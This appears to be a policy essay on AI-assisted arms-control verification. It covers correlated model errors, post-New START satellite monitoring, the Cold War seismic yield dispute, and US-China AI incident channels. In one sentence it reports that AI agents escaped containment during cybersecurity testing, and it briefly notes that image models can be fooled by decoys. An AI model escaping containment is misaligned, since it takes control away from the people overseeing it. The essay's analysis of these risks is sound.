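Correlated errors make agreement between two AI systems less trustworthy. About three-quarters of the sites that both systems flag have violations when their errors are independent, but only a quarter do when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Two identical models with the same threshold always flag the same sites, yet 50 of the 59 sites they flag have no violations.

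Agreeing on thresholds reduces disputes. When the models are identical, different thresholds cause all 42 disputes, so a common threshold removes them. When the models differ, moving both to the stricter setting cuts disputes from 96 to 24, but it raises the chance that both systems miss a given violation from 1% to 9%. Governments that would rather deal with many awkward questions than miss one hidden missile will not want to accept that increase.

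A flag only prompts a closer look, so most of these disputes need not reach diplomats. If each side's analysts independently dismissed nine out of ten false flags and kept all the real ones, the 96 disputes would shrink to about 12. Human analysts with the same error rates as the AI systems would disagree just as often. But AI makes it easier to watch more places, and disputes increase with the number of innocent sites. Searching 10,000 sites for the same ten violations would produce about 950 disputes before any review.

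In a treaty between two states, each side knows the truth about its own sites. The disagreement arises when one state accuses the other, and the accused state runs the published images through its own software to contest the accusation.

### What remains after New START

Much of New START's verification had stopped well before the treaty ended. Inspections ceased during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, arguing that arms control could not be separated from "the conflict in Ukraine or other hostile Western actions", as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). Russia stopped sending data, notifications and missile-test telemetry, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical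 limits.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for another year. Donald Trump turned the offer down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Axios had reported overnight talks about an informal arrangement, but neither president had approved one. Six months later, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cited a source who said there was no dialogue at all.

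Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their declaration contains no limits or verification measures (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)) and sets no timetable (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting could be a starting point but there was no reason to expect negotiations soon (Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026)). At the start of December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

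New START's limits are no longer in force, so there are no violations for American and Russian AI systems to detect, but their estimates of how many weapons the other side has can still conflict. Such conflicts affect bargaining and tempt both sides to plan for the worst. The estimates are also harder to check. If a satellite system counts ten launchers at a base, analysts can no longer compare that count with a current declaration, and the other state doesn't have to answer questions about a discrepancy. The treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors has also lapsed, so a state may hide weapons that it once had to leave visible.

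Satellites can replace some of the verification the two countries have lost. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After New START* concludes that satellites can probably confirm the limits of 700 and 800, because silos, submarines and bombers are large. The warhead limit is much harder to check, since a missile with one warhead can look the same from above as a missile with several.

### Showing weapons to a rival's satellites

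Morić and Korda, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, propose a replacement that needs no inspectors on the ground. Washington and Moscow would keep New START's limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, and again promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would also add *cooperative technical means*, agreed measures by which each state helps the other monitor it from a distance. These measures would require each state to show its weapons to the other, whereas national technical means only require it not to hide them.

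The inspecting side would choose a missile silo and a time window, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed. For bombers, the host would paint a code on each aircraft. Radar satellites, which work through cloud and darkness, would monitor the airbase while an AI system detected, classified and counted the planes. When the sky cleared, a sharper optical satellite would photograph the codes, and analysts would compare them with the declared list.

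Warheads would need a more elaborate display, in which the host removed the cover from a missile's front end so that the other side could count the cones beneath by satellite. Satellite images cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so the count would give only an upper limit on the number of nuclear warheads. The two sides could also assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile instead of counting them, much as New START counted every bomber as one warhead whatever it carried.

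Several of these measures would reduce disagreements between AI systems. Anyone with a sharp enough picture can read a number painted on an aircraft, whereas judging from its shape whether it can carry nuclear weapons takes a trained model or an expert. Each opened silo would also give both sides an example with a known answer for calibrating their models. But the host would control what it displayed, and might skew a rival's model toward detecting missiles only where the host chose to show them.

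The images would have to be very sharp. In one commercial photograph of open submarine hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were loaded missile canisters or protective water seals. The best commercial satellites resolve details about 30 centimetres across. A photograph that Trump posted in 2019 showed that American spy satellites can resolve details of 10 centimetres or smaller. If only one government can see what the bumps are, the two governments have different evidence even though they photographed the same submarine. Some agreements avoid this by giving every member the same data, as the Open Skies observation flights and the test-ban monitoring network were designed to do.

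Morić and Korda accept that a state could still hide a few warheads, but argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to conceal. They cite a State Department assessment from January 2025, nearly two years after Russia's suspension, which found "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty limits. This is good evidence that satellites and other intelligence can monitor launchers without inspectors, but weaker evidence about warheads, because a modest number of extra ones would not count as large-scale.

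The plan looks less promising politically than technically. Morić and Korda expect it to be easier to negotiate because it removes foreign inspectors, whom Putin had objected to. But Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, which involve no inspectors, and it gave the war in Ukraine as its reason.

### If leaders decide anyway, does the analysis matter?

New START's history suggests that AI errors may be a minor problem. Russia suspended the treaty and Trump let it expire for reasons other than disputed photographs or the discovery of extra missiles. Morić and Korda themselves call the framework behind verification "largely political". The treaty's negotiators settled on 18 inspections a year as enough for "effective verification", but they could have chosen another number. If leaders judge compliance by what they want from the relationship, the quality of image analysis should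 matter very little.

The best reply is that analysis affects what leaders can plausibly claim and how much a claim will hurt them. In the 1,000-site example, a government that wanted to leave the treaty could cite any of about 50 innocent sites that its system had flagged, each with a satellite image. If it wanted to stay, it would have to explain to sceptical legislators why its system had flagged 59 sites and its diplomats had raised only ten. A large supply of weak evidence therefore matters more when the decision is more political, because it makes almost any decision easier to defend.

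Reliable monitoring can also support restraint when political relations are poor. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both countries still observed its provisions until 1986, monitoring each other with satellites and other intelligence, without on-site inspections. The limits may have suited both sides' plans, but each would have found it harder to keep to them without some confidence that the other was doing the same.

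The January 2025 finding supports the same conclusion, since the American government cleared Russia of a large breach even while the war in Ukraine was going on. But this does not prove that analysis overrode politics, because the Biden administration had its own reasons to want the limits to survive.

On balance, the objection explains New START's collapse well, but the quality of the evidence would still matter to a future treaty. Negotiators could limit pretexts by agreeing that a software alert alone is never grounds for a complaint. The accusing side would first have to confirm the alert with a second image and an analyst's written reasons, including the innocent explanations the analyst had ruled out.

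## How did Washington and Moscow settle their dispute over nuclear test yields?

Between 1976 and 1990, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed. The argument was about how to convert seismic recordings of the explosions into yields, since the recordings themselves were hardly in dispute. In 1988, each government let the other measure one of its explosions from close by.

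The yield dispute is the closest historical parallel to rival governments relying on different models, but it is imperfect because Soviet officials knew how big their bombs were while the Americans had to estimate. The argument inside the United States is a closer example, since seismologists, a weapons laboratory and senior officials drew opposite conclusions from much the same data.

### From a tremor to a yield

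Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations on other continents can easily detect an explosion of that size, but estimating its yield takes two steps, which van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe in *The Politics of Verification*.

Seismologists first measure the P waves, the compression waves that usually arrive before any others. They take the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, *A*, and divide it by the length of one wave cycle, *T*. The magnitude is then

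*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*,

where the logarithm is to base 10 and *C* corrects for distance. They average this over many stations. Then they convert the magnitude into a yield, *Y*, using a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*.

The coefficients *a* and *b* depend on the test site. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) quotes published values for both countries' main sites. For hard rock below the water table in Nevada, Murphy (1981) gives *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, with *Y* in kilotons. For the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, Ringdal and colleagues (1992) give *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*.

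Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. On the Nevada curve, log *Y* is (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81, or 2.69, so the yield is about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. On the Semipalatinsk curve, log *Y* is (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75, or 2.2, so the yield is about 160 kilotons, close enough to the limit that the excess could be measurement error. Because the scale is logarithmic, a mistake of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

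The two curves differ because of the rock deep beneath the test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the rock under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid. It transmits seismic waves strongly, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there than in Nevada.

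There were early signs that explosions could produce stronger seismic signals at other sites than in Nevada. In 1960 the Soviet delegation at test-ban talks reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced signals like those of a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this without confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues say the report makes sense now that the difference between the sites is known. In 1965 the United States tested an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where the rock is also colder than in Nevada, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

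### Why the accusations lasted

To allow calibration, the treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Jimmy Carter set ratification aside to pursue a complete test ban. Later, senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough, and the data that might have reassured them would arrive only after they had approved it.

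Both governments nevertheless said they would observe the 150-kiloton limit from 1976. The US Air Force centre that monitored nuclear tests soon began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for the Soviet site. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

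The government's own coefficients were classified, but the published curves show roughly how much the correction mattered. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Without a correction, the Nevada curve gives a yield of about 470 kilotons for that magnitude. The full correction at 150 kilotons is 0.4 magnitude units, and applying only half of it still gives about 265 kilotons. A technical panel that cautiously chose a partial correction could therefore make a legal explosion look like a serious violation.

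Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for the US government's repeated charges of "likely" Soviet violations between 1981 and 1990. Outside government, the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. People who believed the Soviets were cheating put the same tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*. In *Physics Today* in 1987, Evernden and Marsh also attributed the charges of cheating to inflated yield estimates.

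The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* took the opposing view, calling any correction for the Soviet site "at best an educated guess". It argued that analysts could still compare Soviet tests at the same site with one another, since the same error would affect them all, and that the pattern suggested violations. The largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site became markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed. If the Soviets had been testing right up to the limit before then, the later tests must have exceeded it.

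But comparing tests at one site shows only that the explosions grew, and the argument assumes that the earlier ones were already at 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment offered another explanation, that the Soviets had moved their larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. There was also evidence for the correction. Seismic waves that travel along the Earth's surface largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. When seismologists compared American and Soviet explosions with equally strong surface waves, the P waves from Nevada were weaker by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Measurements of underground heat also supported the correction, though most of the evidence was indirect.

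With a correction of about this size, the charges looked weak. The study found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have estimated yields above 150 kilotons. About as many American tests came out above the limit when analysts used the same method. Random error would produce this result, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear larger. The treaty's accompanying documents also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

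The study also included estimates by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest Kazakhstan tests from 1976 to 1986. The estimates from P waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Adding surface waves where possible lowered the average to 150. The second average is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the seismologists had chosen their correction of 0.35 to make the estimates from the two kinds of wave agree.

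Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, reached a similar conclusion in its own statistical studies. One of its officials told the Senate in February 1987 that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. In June 1988 the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still told Congress that a violation was likely. He said this was because the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. That uncertainty was a reason to improve the measurements, but it didn't make a violation likely.

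Defence officials also misused the uncertainty. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two and warned that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less was under 1 in 40. If the errors were random, the chance of this happening in two such tests was under 1 in 1,600. Combining three independent types of wave measurement, each accurate to a factor of two, would reduce the random uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. Only calibration could remove an error that affected every reading from the Soviet site.

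### Scientists from outside government

Private scientists reached the Soviet test site before the American government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the site. In September 1987 the two groups recorded chemical explosions of 9 to 20 tons in Kazakhstan. They planned similar blasts of up to 15 tons in Nevada for April 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*.

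These explosions were thousands of times smaller than the treaty limit, so they could show how waves travelled through the rock but not how large the biggest tests had been. Moscow had, however, shown that it would accept foreign instruments near a secret site. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government-run seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, although it was also complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

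### One explosion at each site

Ronald Reagan preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the undamaged length shrinks, which gives the speed of the shock wave. A larger explosion drives a faster wave. The method is called *hydrodynamic* because the rock briefly behaves like a fluid.

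The hot mantle does not affect CORRTEX readings, but analysts still need a model of the rock and an accurate position for the cable. At around 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For one 62-kiloton American test in granite, readings over 4.5 milliseconds gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons. Using a narrower part of the record lowered the average to 60 kilotons, but analysts needed experience of similar rock to know which part to use. The Reagan administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic methods could match this once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

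In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to try the methods together. The plan became the Joint Verification Experiment, in which both sides would take on-site measurements of one nuclear explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*). By June 1988 each country had given the other detailed data on five of its past tests. The Americans flew seven large planeloads of drilling equipment to Kazakhstan because the Soviets could not drill the second hole precisely enough (Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*).

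Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX measured the yield of the Nevada explosion on 17 August 1988 at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, and reported that the American method had registered an American "violation". The chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said that the yield was clearly below the limit and that "neither we nor the Soviets have a problem with that". A yield of 140 was well within CORRTEX's expected error, but Washington had been much less forgiving when Soviet tests gave high readings.

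The 14 September explosion at Semipalatinsk also tested the disputed correction. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated its yield from seismic waves, using curves they had derived beforehand. They got 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. By the published curves above, analysts who applied the Nevada formula to a 113-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would estimate about 360 kilotons with no correction and about 200 with half the correction.

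The result is strong evidence against using the Nevada formula unchanged. It is weaker evidence of the exact size of the correction, because the seismic estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.62, giving a range of about 70 to 183 kilotons.

In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of many past tests. Seismic instruments in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones, and their readings matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Although the Soviets had apparently given permission, the American government would not release the yields it had received for five past tests, so outside seismologists could not use them to check either government.

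### What settled the dispute

In a 1988 statement kept by the Reagan Library, the White House concluded that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, although the seven planeloads of drilling equipment make "unintrusive" questionable. Advocates of seismic monitoring concluded instead that calibrated seismometers could measure yields without foreign crews at every large test. On 1 June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. They accepted both on-site measurement and seismic monitoring of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons.

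In February 1990 Bush's first report on Soviet compliance had already replaced the phrase "likely violation" with a statement that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. This softened the accusation without admitting error. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and ratification followed on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The last Soviet nuclear test had taken place on 24 October, so the new procedures never measured a Soviet explosion under the ratified treaty.

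Van der Vink and Paine argue that the technical dispute was largely a way for American officials to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX suited that purpose because it requires preparations at an announced site and so cannot measure secret tests. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that colleagues who opposed a ban saw these limitations as advantages. Van der Vink and Paine had a stake in the argument, as van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, but the former official's account is hard to dismiss. Honest scientific doubt can explain why the dispute began, when the evidence for the correction was indirect, but it does not easily explain why the White House turned down seismic stations that would have provided better evidence.

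Better relations under Gorbachev made the experiment possible, and the experiment may have improved relations between the weapons laboratories. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that meeting American nuclear physicists mattered more than developing the monitoring procedures. Because relations improved at the same time as the new measurements were introduced, it is impossible to say how much the measurements alone would have achieved.

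### What carries over to AI

Using a formula based on Nevada tests to estimate yields in Kazakhstan is like using an image model on views missing from its training pictures. Averaging readings from more seismic stations could not correct the error, because the formula converted every Soviet magnitude to a yield in the same mistaken way. Likewise, a government cannot correct a badly trained model's errors by running it on more similar images.

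The seismologists had their curve before the on-site measurement at Semipalatinsk, so the result could have proved them wrong. In a joint evaluation of AI systems, rivals would similarly need to freeze their models and record the models' answers before learning the correct ones. They would also need to trust those correct answers. Many American experts doubted the value of Soviet yield figures that nobody could check, and having both teams at both sites answered that objection. A declared list of missile launchers would be a weak test for AI systems unless inspectors from both sides could confirm it.

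Seismologists could also argue about the formula in public. It had two main coefficients and a correction with a known physical cause. Washington classified its own coefficients, but long before the test-ban monitoring network existed, outsiders could derive others from recordings made in countries such as Norway. Researchers outside a military cannot similarly reconstruct a model trained on secret images. Even with access to it, they would find millions or billions of trained values, few with a meaning that two governments could negotiate over.

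A seismic calibration also lasts longer than a correction to an image model. One or two explosions can improve later estimates across a geologically similar area, because the rock stays the same. Correcting an image model's mistake about one launcher may not help with the next, and a software update can introduce new mistakes. Image models may also be easier to deceive. The Office of Technology Assessment found no credible way to muffle an explosion above 10 kilotons, but a few car tyres may be enough to confuse software looking for a bomber.

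Finally, each nuclear test had a yield that instruments could measure, just as inspectors can count launchers. But if an AI system puts the chance of an attack at 50%, no instrument can check that estimate, and neither an attack nor its absence would prove it wrong.

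## What have hotlines and incident channels achieved?

When no instrument can show whether an attack is coming, a government can still ask its rival about the rival's actions. The United States and the Soviet Union built several channels for this during the Cold War. They sometimes corrected specific mistakes quickly, but the evidence that they prevented a war is weak.

### The hotline between leaders

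During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy in Washington handed its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, he announced it on Radio Moscow, partly to save time.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried text rather than voice, between teleprinters connected by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated. Text gave leaders time to think before answering and translators time to translate accurately. Crews at the Pentagon staffed the American terminal around the clock and sent regular test messages.

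American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Sixth Fleet sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet ships in the area could have thought the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt's president.

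Two days later Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might act, including by military means, if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Llewellyn Thompson, an American adviser, checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military", which he could not have done with a phone call. Johnson then moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria without mentioning it on the hotline, expecting the Soviets to notice. In Jervis's terms, the fleet movement was closer to an index than to a signal like Kosygin's warning.

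The hotline also carried a false explanation. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter used it to protest to Leonid Brezhnev, who replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president who had supposedly made the invitation. Because Carter had other evidence, he was able to quickly say in public that the claim was obviously false.

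### Rules for ships and notices for missiles

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers twice scraped against the USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 barred captains from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or shining searchlights at their bridges, and set signals for announcing manoeuvres. Complaints went through naval attachés, and naval officers from both countries met every year to review them. Because these officers knew how ships move, they could usually settle a dispute over a near-collision without involving their leaders.

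Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. But in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, after warning by radio that they might. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through waters that the Soviet Union considered closed to them. Each side understood what the other was doing, so better communication could not have helped.

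The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine messages. One is in the State Department and the other is in Russia's defence ministry. Their staff exchange written notices in fixed formats, day and night. Under a 1988 agreement, each country uses them to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, giving the date, the launch area and the expected impact area. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

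In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It can carry nuclear warheads, and radar and satellites cannot show whether it does. The Pentagon said Russia had sent a warning through the centres shortly before the launch. The Kremlin's spokesman said the notice had gone out automatically, 30 minutes ahead, although the 1988 agreement did not cover that type of missile. Washington knew from the notice that a launch was coming, but had to judge for itself whether the warhead was conventional.

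The centres have also carried accusations. In 2013 Washington and Moscow added a channel to them for messages about cyber incidents, the closest precedent for an AI incident channel. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Officials saw no increase in attacks on the voting process on election day, but they could not know whether the message was the reason.

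### The notice that never reached the radar crews

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks before, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radar near Murmansk, who saw a large rocket rising off the coast. It was bigger than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and its stages separated much like those of an American submarine-launched missile.

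The crews reported a possible attack. After several minutes, the radar data showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to his commanders, for the first time. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some doubt that Yeltsin seriously considered a launch.

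In 1995, Moscow had been notified of the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar operators. If a government's AI system monitors its radar, officials must also enter launch notices into that system in a form it can match with a radar track. Software could make this match much faster than a clerk, but the 1995 failure could recur if the foreign ministry's database and the radar network did not exchange data.

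### Did these channels prevent a war?

No one can say how the crises of 1967 and 1973 would have gone without the hotline. Leaders on both sides had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war, and they had got through the Cuban crisis with coded letters and a radio broadcast. Governments also tend to create channels when relations are improving. The hotline came in the same summer as a partial nuclear test ban, and the naval agreement was signed at the same summit as the first limits on strategic weapons. If fewer crises followed, the better relations may be the reason.

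The long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union is also poor evidence that the hotline worked. Suppose the risk of war was 1% a year and the hotline did nothing. The chance of avoiding war for the 28 years from 1963 to 1991 would still be 0.99²⁸, or about 75%. If the hotline halved the annual risk, the chance would be 0.995²⁸, or about 87%. Peace would be only about 1.15 times as likely with a hotline that halved the risk as with one that did nothing, so the peace should barely change anyone's opinion of the hotline.

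Even when states use a channel to agree to stop fighting, the channel may not be the reason they agreed. On 10 May 2025 Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to cease fire that afternoon. Donald Trump said American mediation had ended the fighting, while India insisted the two armies had settled it directly.

There is better evidence for smaller effects. In his message about the *Liberty*, Johnson told Moscow the purpose of a flight that Soviet forces could see but could not explain. A state could similarly use a channel to explain the dispersed troops in the earlier example, though its rival might not believe the explanation.

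### Washington, Beijing and the unanswered call

The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a line between their defence ministries since 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

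China's political system may also make such calls hard to answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials avoid communicating with Washington until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days or longer. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports her further point that the hierarchy discourages junior officers from taking the initiative. The remedy depends on why Beijing does not answer. If it refuses to talk in order to show anger, a better line will not make it answer, but if officials lack permission to speak, leaders could authorise some replies in advance.

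Beijing may find it easier to send notices than to hold conversations. In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific and told the United States beforehand, though the two countries had no agreement requiring it. The Pentagon welcomed the notice as a way to avoid misperception.

Two months later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Stokes and Remler write in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that the statement took a year of "grinding diplomacy". They want officials from both countries to work out what it means in practice. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the analysis behind that decision, so a president who keeps full control could still act on an AI system's false report of an attack.

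### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

In September 2026, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, at talks in New York between the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng. Trump and Xi agreed to it in Washington later that month. CNN's story about the Chinese cargo ship had appeared on 18 September, but officials have not said that the incident led to the alert system.

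Each government published its own version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
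| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI". After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's Chinese-language report used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence in Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" in Trump's. The English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), leaves out Trump's remark about super intelligence.

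For now this is mostly branding, since Trump prefers the new name. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a duty officer who understood "SI incident" that way might not report a failure in an ordinary chatbot.

Governments can also use the same words, such as "human control", to mean different things. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the Chinese and U.S. accounts of the leaders' May 2026 summit and found that both governments promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

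### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to share practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

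Afterwards he announced a further agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three descriptions he gave of it. He said first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover even a drone choosing its route or a program blocking a hacker, while the other two might not cover a serious cyberattack, depending on what counts as major.

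China's account is broader and vaguer. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but Xinhua's reports mention neither military operations nor the incident channel. Such readouts are selective, so these omissions do not prove that Bessent was wrong, but his description remains the only detailed one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is open. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

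### What counts as an incident?

The September announcement did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stokes and Remler suggest two candidates, an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target and a collision between two countries' autonomous ships. Either would directly affect the other country. It is less clear whether other cases would count. CNAS also reports that four American companies disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment while being tested on cybersecurity tasks. Beijing might want to hear about such an escape even if the agent never touched a Chinese computer, while Washington might regard it as a company's private business. The false intelligence report about the cargo ship would also be hard to classify, since the AI had attacked nothing.

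The definition also determines how each state interprets the other's silence. If Beijing believes Washington must report every escaped agent, it may treat an unreported one as a concealed attack, when Washington might have judged it too minor to mention.

The US and Chinese governments have not said who will staff the line or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The arms-control department of China's foreign ministry is formally responsible for AI, while several departments share that responsibility in Washington. The two militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so an officer reporting an AI failure on a warship might have to choose between two channels.

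Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published their recommendations shortly before the September summit. Both belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over a hotline, the first government could explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

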